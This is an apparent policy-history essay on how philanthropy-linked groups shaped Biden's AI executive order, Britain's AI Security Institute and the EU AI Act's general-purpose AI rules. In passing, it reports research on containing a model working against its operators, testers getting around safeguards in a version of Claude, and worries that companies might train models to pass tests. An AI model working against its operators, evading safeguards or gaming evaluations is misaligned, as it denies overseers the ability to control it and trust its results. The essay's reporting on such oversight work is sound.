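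These were high limits for 2023. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a cluster would have needed about 320,000 of them to qualify. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, Biden set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which a cluster of that size would reach in 17 minutes.

The standards agency NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The Energy Department had to build its own tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. But section 4 didn't give anyone the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

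The biosecurity provisions mostly dealt with companies that make DNA to order. The White House science office would write a framework to encourage these companies to check the sequences and the customers. Federal agencies that fund life sciences would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Private buyers without federal funding could still use other suppliers. Biden also asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and commissioned a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies.

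### Alstott's six recommendations

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to a Senate subcommittee. Like Matheny, he had worked at IARPA, the White House science office and the National Security Council before joining RAND. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), he made six recommendations, four on AI and two on synthetic DNA. Senator Ted Cruz later claimed that the order "captures all six".

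| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 did | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Make large clusters report to the government, secure their systems and check who runs very large computations | Required reports, but set no security standard; planned checks only on foreign customers of American cloud companies | Partly |
| Require developers of the most powerful models to protect them from theft | Required them to report how they protected them | Partly |
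| Have independent assessors review models before training, during it and before release, and hold back unsafe ones | Required companies to report test results | Mostly no |
| Create a safe harbor for sharing safety and security problems | No such provision | No |
| Make sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, check their customers | Encouraged customer checks; restricted federally funded buyers | Partly |
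| Require screening of DNA fragments above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Encouraged screening; restricted federally funded buyers; set no length | Partly |

Cruz was nearly right about the subjects, since five of the six appear in section 4 in some form. But Biden adopted none of the six in full. The largest gap is on independent assessment, which Alstott modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. An official who reads a company's test results after the fact has much less power than the FAA, which can block a launch.

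The closest match between Alstott's suggestions and the order is the figure of 10²⁶ operations. Alstott suggested it as a possible threshold for security rules and described a system of that size as several times larger than any made before. The order uses the same number, which suggests a shared source but does not show who proposed it first. RAND was already in touch with the White House, and Alstott could have been repeating a figure that officials had settled on.

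Alstott wanted reporting for clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, but the White House set a much higher limit. Ten thousand A100s could perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly a thirtieth of the order's limit. Nvidia's newer H100 was about three times as fast, so 10,000 of them would reach about a tenth of the limit. Under the order, a company could own 10,000 of either chip without reporting the cluster, though it would still have to report a model that passed the training threshold. Ten thousand A100s would need about a year at full speed to reach that threshold.

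The White House was also more cautious than Alstott about regulating models whose weights anyone can download. Alstott wanted oversight of releases, warning that nobody can stop a model from spreading once its developer publishes it in full. Biden asked only for a public consultation and a report.

Alstott's first four recommendations also resemble some of the ideas that Muehlhauser, who had recommended the April gift to RAND, had published five months earlier. Muehlhauser may have supported RAND because people there already agreed with him, and many AI safety specialists held these views in 2023, so the similarity doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to propose.

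The written testimony doesn't mention Open Philanthropy, so senators would not have learned about the gift from it. A footnote describes RAND's policy of disclosing who pays for its published research, then adds that testimony is not a research publication.

Alstott told the senators that existing models could already help people carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. This was a stronger claim than some of RAND's other work could support, since the RAND study that Berger and Oehlsen later cited found no substantial increase in the risk. Both can be true, because a model can help a little without raising the risk much, but a senator who heard only the testimony would probably have been more alarmed than one who also knew of the study.

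### How much RAND wrote

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped write the order. Cruz summarized the evidence in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted. Matheny had openly acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND assisted the White House with the drafting. According to Politico, RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

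RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that its researchers had offered technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. This is consistent with his earlier remark, since a think tank's president can describe his staff's work without having taken part in it.

"Substantial" drafts are harder to reconcile with "initial recommendations". Officials can still rewrite a long early draft, and the comparison with Alstott's testimony suggests that something like this happened. If RAND's drafts followed his recommendations, the White House kept many of the subjects but removed most of the mandatory requirements. But RAND may have sent officials milder proposals than Alstott gave the Senate. Outsiders can't compare the drafts with the final order without seeing them.

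Matheny's acknowledgment is the strongest evidence, because he made it before the controversy and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. RAND staff seem to have helped write parts of section 4, which is a more direct role than CSET's published papers had in the chip rules.

Open Philanthropy's part in this is less clear. Cruz correctly pointed out that it gave RAND $16 million in 2023, but it awarded $10.5 million of that in October, the month Biden signed the order, which was probably too late to pay for much of the work on it. The April gift could have paid for some of that work, since part of it went to research for policymakers, but the gift notices don't mention the order. RAND also had government contracts and former White House staff, so officials might well have asked for its help without Open Philanthropy's money.

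### Checking Cruz's letter

Cruz sent the letter on September 13, 2024. He asked RAND to explain its role in the order and to identify everyone there who had worked on it or advised officials about it. He also asked for a list of staff who had been paid by another organization for their work at RAND since January 2021. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) notes that he also requested a list of meetings.

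These were reasonable questions, but some of the facts behind them were out of date. Cruz told Matheny, "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists Matheny as one of the first trustees, but he resigned in December 2023, nine months before the letter, according to a company notice reproduced in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). By the time of the letter, the trust had three members, because Paul Christiano had also left, in April 2024, to work for the government.

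Cruz would have had a better case if he had described Matheny as a former Anthropic trustee instead of a current one. His letter dates Anthropic's announcement of the trustees to September 19, 2023, the day Alstott testified, so Matheny was a trustee when RAND was helping the White House and when Biden signed an order that would apply to Anthropic. Anthropic says the trustees had no financial interest in the company. Its notice says Matheny left to preempt any conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, which suggests that he or the company also saw a potential conflict.

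Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its main donors had invested in Anthropic but didn't run it. Cruz was more accurate in noting that Horizon had placed fellows at RAND while Matheny sat on Horizon's board.

The letter's main charge was that section 4 set out a plan to control speech, which Cruz connected to misinformation research that RAND had done for the Department of Homeland Security. The text of section 4 gives this little support, since nothing in it directs companies to remove political opinions. Its rules on synthetic content mainly call for ways to label and detect material made by AI, and for guidance on labeling the government's own content. They also cover ways to prevent sexual images of children and of real people who haven't consented.

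He also claimed that the order let officials monitor every company developing or even considering an AI model, but its thresholds exempted nearly all of them. If Alstott was right about the size of existing systems, no general-purpose model finished by September 2023 would have reached the threshold.

### What outlived the repeal

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the basis for the reporting duties in section 4.2. Three days later, he told officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Fortune (2025) reported his administration's argument that Biden's "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would stifle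 innovation and threaten America's lead.

Two RAND researchers had warned in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quoted in his letter, that a new president could overturn the order, and they recommended that Congress consider more permanent laws. Executive orders are attractive to think tanks because a few well-placed officials can adopt their advice quickly, but the next president can revoke an order just as quickly.

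Government testing of AI models continued after the Biden administration. The Biden-era AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. That month, the center announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before their public release, Fortune (2026) reported.

In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government reviews of new models. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), officials had become alarmed by more powerful models, especially after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the new order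 resemble those in Biden's.

The new order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release, so companies can refuse a review. But it does provide for a government review of a model before its public release, and in that respect it is closer to Alstott's testimony than Biden's order, which required companies to report but set up no such review. RAND and its donors probably don't deserve much credit for the administration's change of mind, which followed a demonstration of what a real model could do.

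### RAND in 2026

Matheny still led RAND in March 2026, when it appointed Matan Chorev to run its Global and Emerging Risks division (RAND, 2026). The division includes centers on AI security, the geopolitics of human-level AI, and China. The China center is presumably the one Matheny helped start with the October 2023 gift.

The Center on AI, Security, and Technology builds on RAND's Meselson Center and the Technology and Security Policy Center, which Alstott had directed and which received the $6 million gift. It studies how much computing power advanced AI needs, how to protect models from theft and how AI could help someone make a biological weapon. It also develops AI analysts to do some of its own research. The center and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, run Canary, a project on biosecurity and testing the most advanced models.

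*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), part of this work, draws on 26 exercises in which participants responded to severe economic disruption caused by advanced AI. They had to work out what preparations a government would need if it could lose economic stability, public legitimacy and technical control at about the same time.

RAND has also adapted to the new administration. Its spokesperson told Fox News in September 2025 that treating AI as an existential threat was "not the lens" RAND used, and that much of its analysis covered parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, such as model evaluations, secure data centers and energy. Researchers worried about catastrophe could do most of that work and still study the risks that concerned them, as CSET's staff had found with security questions.

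RAND as a whole relies on federal funding, but it says much of the AI center's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors." Open Philanthropy therefore had less influence over RAND than it once had over CSET, though it may have been very important to the AI center.

Federal funding is also risky when an administration is suspicious of the institution. RAND cut 11 percent of its staff, which the Southern California News Group estimated at more than 260 people, and said it was returning to the staffing levels of a few years earlier. LayoffTracker's *RAND Corp* lists 73 permanent layoffs at the Santa Monica headquarters, effective in November 2025. RAND also hired a lobbying firm, Mercury, when it came under pressure over federal funding. That engagement ended in 2026 with no visible policy result, according to Legis1.

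## Supplying expertise to the UK's AI taskforce and institute

In September 2023, a British government AI taskforce named Jeff Alstott and his RAND colleagues among its partners, twelve days before he testified to the US Senate. Britain hired AI researchers into a public body and paid them with public money, while Washington often borrowed specialists from universities and nonprofits.

### From economic growth to safety

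The taskforce began as a plan for economic growth. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced it in March 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million on April 24. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* emphasized "sovereign" British capabilities and the use of large AI models in public services. It presented safety mainly as a way to win public trust so that more people would use the technology.

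Eight weeks later, on June 18, Sunak appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. The priorities had changed by then, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the coming months, ahead of a global summit that fall. Hogarth had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. To limit conflicts of interest, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built such models or safety tools for them.

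When he arrived, the technology department employed one researcher who specialized in the most advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. The taskforce renamed itself the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. It reported that in 11 weeks its team's combined relevant experience had grown from Rajkumar's three years to more than 50 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director, and others came from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety nonprofits.

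The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. China and the United States were among the 29 signatories of a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Sunak made the taskforce a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, according to a note to Irving's *Why I joined AISI*, and remains a directorate of the technology department.

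### Who had ties to effective altruism

Several people and groups that worked with the taskforce or later joined the institute have documented ties to Open Philanthropy or its grantees, though some of these ties are weak or came later.

| Person or body | Role in Britain | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Taskforce partner, September 2023 | Part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an Open Philanthropy grantee |
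| Paul Christiano | Taskforce advisory board, September 2023 | Ran ARC |
| RAND | Taskforce partner, September 2023 | Gifts from Open Philanthropy since April 2023 |
| Redwood Research | Taskforce partner, September 2023 | More than $70 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 |
| GovAI | Research on regulating the most powerful models, July 2023 | Open Philanthropy grantee |
| Jade Leung | Institute's chief technology officer by January 2025, later also the prime minister's AI adviser | Co-wrote a paper led by GovAI |
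| Geoffrey Irving | Institute's research director from April 2024, then chief scientist | Since 2026, leads a nonprofit funded by Coefficient Giving |

ARC Evals was especially close to Open Philanthropy. It tested whether AI models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and had done so for OpenAI and Anthropic before the taskforce recruited it. The group is now called METR, and an old version of its home page lists two advisers, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy. The funder also gave ARC Evals's parent organization $1.25 million in November 2022, according to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*.

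Christiano also served, like Matheny, on the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the British government wanted to test. The taskforce said all its appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest.

Leung's tie is much weaker. She was a lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), which called for more oversight of advanced models. Writing a paper with GovAI staff shows that she shared some of their interests, but not what she thought of effective altruism.

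Matt Clifford, Hogarth, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are also often mentioned. Clifford, co-founder of the startup investor Entrepreneur First, advised on setting up the taskforce, helped represent Sunak in preparing the summit and became vice chair of the advisory board. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, was a taskforce partner. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was not on the list of partners, but one of its researchers, Jess Whittlestone, co-wrote the GovAI paper. Official announcements describe their roles but not their donors or beliefs, so they don't show whether any of the four had ties to effective altruism.

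The taskforce was also broader than the table suggests. Three of the seven initial members of its advisory board were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a fourth was a family doctor. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* gives a fuller list of nine partner organizations. At least three have received money from Open Philanthropy or its successor, directly or through a parent body, but the list also includes the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits and the British AI company Faculty.

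### Why Sunak turned to extreme risks

In September 2023, Politico Europe examined the government's turn toward extreme AI risks. Spiked later published a much harsher article, *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), which declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and that money from Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried had bought their ideas respectability.

Much of what happened has simpler explanations. ChatGPT came out weeks after Sunak took office, and his government soon had to decide what to do about it. In a March 2023 policy paper, the government concluded that it was too early to regulate the models behind such chatbots.

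AI companies then began warning Sunak about the risks of AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed him that year on whether AI was an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). In May, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic visited Downing Street together. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that after a polite discussion of the economy, Sunak surprised them by asking why they had signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

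The dates don't quite fit. By TIME's account, the meeting took place about three weeks before Sunak's June 12 speech, or roughly a week before the Center for AI Safety published the statement. Sunak may have heard about the statement in advance, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. Either way, the companies' warnings and the safety nonprofits' work partly overlap as explanations, since a nonprofit organized the statement that the chief executives signed.

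Britain was also looking for a role after leaving the European Union. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace the idea of a summit to 2018, when a House of Lords committee proposed holding one in London on the ethical use of AI. The UK could bring governments together even though it could not match American or Chinese spending on AI models. Sunak said in June 2023 that he wanted the UK to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation."

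Concern about extreme risks wasn't completely new in government either. Boris Johnson had warned the United Nations about "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019, and a section at the end of the government's 2021 AI strategy proposed work on catastrophic dangers. Little came of either at first. (Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history at GovAI, one of the groups whose influence is in question, but TIME's reporting supports their account of the main events in 2023.)

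The timing suggests that ChatGPT and the AI companies did more than the donors to change Sunak's mind. Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk since 2015, but British policy focused mostly on bias, transparency and jobs until 2022. The taskforce changed direction within eight weeks in the spring of 2023. At the time, the heads of the leading laboratories were telling the prime minister that their own products could be catastrophic, which could alarm a politician who had never heard of effective altruism.

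The donors probably mattered more once Sunak wanted a safety program, because he then needed people who had already studied how an AI system might escape control or help someone build a weapon. Few such people worked outside the AI companies, and Open Philanthropy had spent years supporting the groups where many of those few worked. This gave the donors real influence without any capture of Westminster, since the people available to do a job affect how it gets done.

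GovAI may also have helped spread the term "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models. Its July paper was about frontier AI, and in September the taskforce added "frontier" to its name. This evidence is only suggestive, because leading AI companies were also using the word and had formed a Frontier Model Forum.

By October, Sunak was urging other countries to say that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. A week later, he raised the possibility of human extinction in a speech, according to Heale (2023) in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*. He also said in the speech that the UK would not "rush to regulate." Safety advocates may have captured his government, but they got its attention and a testing program, not the binding rules that many of them wanted. In February 2024, the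 Centre for Long-Term Resilience was still complaining that moving too slowly carried considerable risks.

### Public money and borrowed access

Britain's method avoided some of the problems that American critics had found with Horizon's fellows. The technology department employed the taskforce's staff, and voters could see who was paying for the program. The department's most senior civil servant answered for the spending, and its ministers answered to Parliament. Staff who left had to follow the usual government rules on taking outside jobs.

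The separation wasn't perfect. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on governing new technology, joined the taskforce on secondment, much like the American staff loans, and the taskforce didn't disclose who would pay them. Private money has since come in more openly. The institute set up the Alignment Project, which has outside partners and funds research on making AI follow human intentions. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution to the project. OpenAI is therefore a donor to a program run by the institute that tests its models.

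Public funding also didn't give the government power over the AI companies. In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would provide "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what this meant. According to TIME, British officials first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then demand the same. The officials soon realized they could do most of their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface, and privately admitted asking for the weights had been a mistake.

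They still worried that companies would watch the tests and train their models to pass them. Under the compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. Testers could find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus by asking it to design experiments with a harmless one, since much of the skill is the same.

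### What the institute has produced

By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute and its American counterpart found that testers could routinely get around the safeguards in a version of Claude. In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which other national institutes and independent evaluators now use.

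Some of the institute's research deals with dangers that companies had barely started to address. When it began studying how to contain a model working against its operators, no developer had defenses in place, so the institute's researchers simulated the defenses and attacked them. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since started monitoring their models for this kind of behavior, though he doesn't claim that the institute caused this.

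The AI Security Institute has also measured how far openly available models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It put the gap at four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Officials can use this gap to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes available to anyone.

Its staff have also influenced policy more directly. In his first days there, Irving helped word the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

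Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong" but found that this one moved as fast as a startup. Clark has an interest in getting along with the people who test his company's models, but *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also calls the institute highly effective and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

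It is harder to tell whether the models became safer. The institute often doesn't disclose its results or whether a company acted on them, and it can't certify that a model is safe. Irving told TIME that the science of testing isn't strong enough to rule out all the risks. The institute also can't force a company to cooperate. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules on the most powerful models, but in November 2026 the institute still had no legal right to access those models.

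This became a serious problem in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing Politico, write that the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days, but the episode exposed a weakness that Britain could not fix by hiring more people.

### A chief scientist leaves for a philanthropic grant

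Irving left the institute in 2026 to start Resolution, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI alignment. He said he was moving back to California for family reasons. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the organization's founding to June and its grant announcement to the second week of July.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms the amount, of which $108 million is a base and $52 million depends on the organization hiring well enough and needing the computing power. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, so the two sides were probably talking by late May, before Resolution's launch.

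The full grant is larger than the £100 million (about $127 million) with which the British government set up its taskforce, though the base alone is somewhat smaller. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. The institute has recruited well despite paying less than private companies, but it must now also compete for staff with a well-funded charity.

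Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau left the institute's alignment team with Irving to help found Resolution, which said more of their colleagues would follow. That team had run the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the project's first 60 grants and put the fund at £27 million. The institute therefore lost several of the people best able to judge such research.

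Leung also stepped back that September, for personal reasons, so the institute lost two senior technical leaders within months. She gave up her full-time posts to become the institute's vice chair and a government security adviser, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

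Irving's departure is evidence that the field is small. In 2023 the British government drew on nonprofits that Open Philanthropy had funded, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving funded a nonprofit led by former government employees. None of this shows that Irving favored Coefficient Giving while he worked for the government. He had come from Google DeepMind, and the grant came two years after he started at the institute.

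The move may still be good for safety research. Irving used to think most of this research belonged inside AI companies, but he came to see that as "a bad take", because their safety teams tend to pursue the same few approaches. Resolution wants to try many others and be free to raise the alarm if they fail. But the move replaces a public employer with a single private donor, whose main backers invested early in Anthropic. Irving also planned to keep advising the institute, which would give the British government a technical adviser whose organization depends on Coefficient Giving.

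## Advocacy on general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

Philanthropy-funded groups lobbied openly on the AI Act while the European Union was writing it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, registered as a lobbyist and published the articles it wanted the law to include. Anyone can compare those articles with the text that passed, whereas RAND's drafts for the White House are still private.

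EU lawmaking also leaves a record of successive drafts. The European Commission proposes a law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, each adopt their own version, and negotiators from all three then settle the final text in private. A different country chairs the Council every six months and writes its compromise drafts.

### A law about uses

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems largely by their "intended purpose", a concept from EU product safety law. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposed strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and border control. Sorting by purpose works well for a program that reads X-rays, but Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that GPT-3, one of the best language models of its time, had come out in June 2020 without any intended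 purpose.

The developer of such a model could therefore escape the high-risk requirements. A small company that built a hiring tool on the model would have to meet them, although it might know little about how the developer had trained it.

The Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated," according to Council minutes that Schyns (2023) obtained and cited in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) disagreed early. Its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), published that August, cited GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with violence as evidence that the draft missed some of AI's risks. General-purpose AI wasn't yet FLI's main focus, since its *Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021) put a ban on harmful manipulation at the top of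 its recommendations.

### Two drafts from the Council

The Slovenian presidency's draft of November 2021 made the gap explicit. Under its new Article 52a, selling a general-purpose system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements" of the law, as quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Only someone who put the system to a regulated use would have duties.

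FLI responded by proposing its own articles in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). It wanted the law to define general-purpose AI by a system's capabilities, including ones its developer never intended. Developers would have to assess foreseeable misuse, and an outside body would check each system before it went on sale. FLI mainly argued that a flaw in one model could spread to hundreds of products whose makers couldn't find or fix it.

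The French presidency's draft of May 13, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), reversed the Slovenian approach. If a general-purpose system might be put to a high-risk use, its developer would have to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and security. But the developer would check its own compliance, and could avoid the requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith. Small and medium-sized companies would be exempt.

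Both documents propose Articles 4a, 4b and 4c, but the shared numbering does not show that France copied FLI, because FLI mentions in its paper that the French were already considering a move to Article 4a. France adopted the general idea that developers should have duties, which the Dutch organization ALLAI had also argued for, but rejected the outside checks.

Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to developers, and Microsoft saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. In September 2022 ten software associations asked the EU to leave it out, according to Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022). That month the US government warned the Council in an unofficial paper that the duties could be very burdensome and in some cases impossible to meet.

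The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, advised its members against signing the industry letter. It saw no benefit for them because exempting large developers would leave smaller companies with the work of complying. This supports FLI's practical argument and comes from a group with no obvious interest in AI catastrophe.

In October, FLI and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, signed a letter with eight other groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights. In the letter, published by the Future of Life Institute (2022), they asked lawmakers to protect people at "the source of the value chain." According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), the signers wanted developers and users to share responsibility based on their resources and their control over the system.

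In December 2022, the Council adopted a position that kept general-purpose AI in the law but left the Commission to set the duties later, through what Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* calls implementing acts. Schyns expected this to take at least a year and a half. The advocates had defeated the Slovenian exemption but had not secured any specific duties in its place. The Council also still defined these systems by what their makers intended.

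### Parliament after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, days before the Council adopted its position. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Lawmakers could now try a general-purpose system themselves. The French draft had included rules on such systems six months earlier, although Boine and Rolnick date their addition to this moment. Governments and lobbyists had already been arguing about the problem for a year when ChatGPT made it urgent.

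In Parliament, the Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk, while parties on the right preferred to put most duties on whoever adapted a system to a particular use. As late as February 2023, Schyns thought Parliament might postpone the question too.

Companies had better access to members, who had reported 1,012 meetings about AI by mid-January 2023, 56 percent of them with companies or trade associations. Google had the most, with 28. The consumer organization BEUC had 18 and European Digital Rights had 11, while neither FLI nor The Future Society made the top ten. These figures are incomplete because most members didn't have to report meetings.

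FLI noted in 2022 that Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, had suggested a version of its definition in a draft parliamentary committee opinion. Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's office, later said Parliament aimed to cover the whole chain from a model's developer to its final user.

Some of the strongest support for regulating developers of general-purpose AI came from people unsympathetic to effective altruism. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the movement, joined researchers from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere in a policy brief that opposed exempting these developers. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk* reports 57 further signatories.

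On June 14, 2023, Parliament adopted a text that separately defined general-purpose systems and "foundation models", the large models on which many products are built. It required developers to identify risks, test their models and document them in detail. This was the biggest step toward what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted. In a position paper for the final negotiations, FLI (2023) asked for one broad definition covering foundation models and generative AI, and for an AI Office that would talk to developers before they released more advanced systems.

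### The deadlock and the deal

That fall, France turned against the kind of rules it had begun to write during its Council presidency. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) attributes much of this shift to two European AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral's head of EU relations was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs with access to President Macron. He had also helped start a letter in which 150 European companies called the law a threat to competitiveness.

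French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October. Afterward the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI," according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. In November the three governments opposed binding rules for foundation models, and the negotiations stopped. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association, and its allies recommended that any rules focus on sharing information and helping customers comply.

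FLI's EU research lead, Risto Uuk, and its co-founder, Jaan Tallinn, wrote an op-ed arguing that an exemption would hurt startups, and FLI published a comparison of the competing proposals, according to its newsletter *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023). The Future Society met the staff of European commissioners by video on October 6, November 23 and November 30. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* also urged lawmakers to keep the rules.

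Negotiators reached a deal on December 8 after a 36-hour session. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold President Biden had set five weeks earlier. A developer can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models. These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

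| FLI's articles, May 2022 | French draft, May 2022 | Final law | Did FLI get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define systems by what they can do | By the maker's intention | By what models can do | Yes |
| Put duties on the original developer | Yes, unless it excludes high-risk uses | Yes, with some open-source exemptions | Mostly |
| Assess foreseeable misuse | Treat possible high-risk uses as intended | Only for models with systemic risk | Partly |
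| Outside check before sale | Developer checks itself | Developer tests its own model | No |

The compute threshold wasn't in FLI's articles, which would have applied to every general-purpose system. It made the strictest duties much narrower, and probably easier for France and Germany to accept, because few European companies could afford to train a model that large. But the law's preamble lists concerns that effective altruists share, including biological weapons, models that copy themselves and loss of human control, along with discrimination and disinformation.

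Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### Who paid for the lobbying

Open Philanthropy had little to do with FLI's campaign. Its records list six grants to FLI, totaling $1.9 million, and the latest is labeled 2020, before the Commission published its draft.

FLI's wealth comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave it a large amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him half the supply. FLI sold the coins for around $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, though Buterin had expected FLI to get no more than $10 million to $25 million. Open Philanthropy's grants to FLI total less than half a percent of what he gave.

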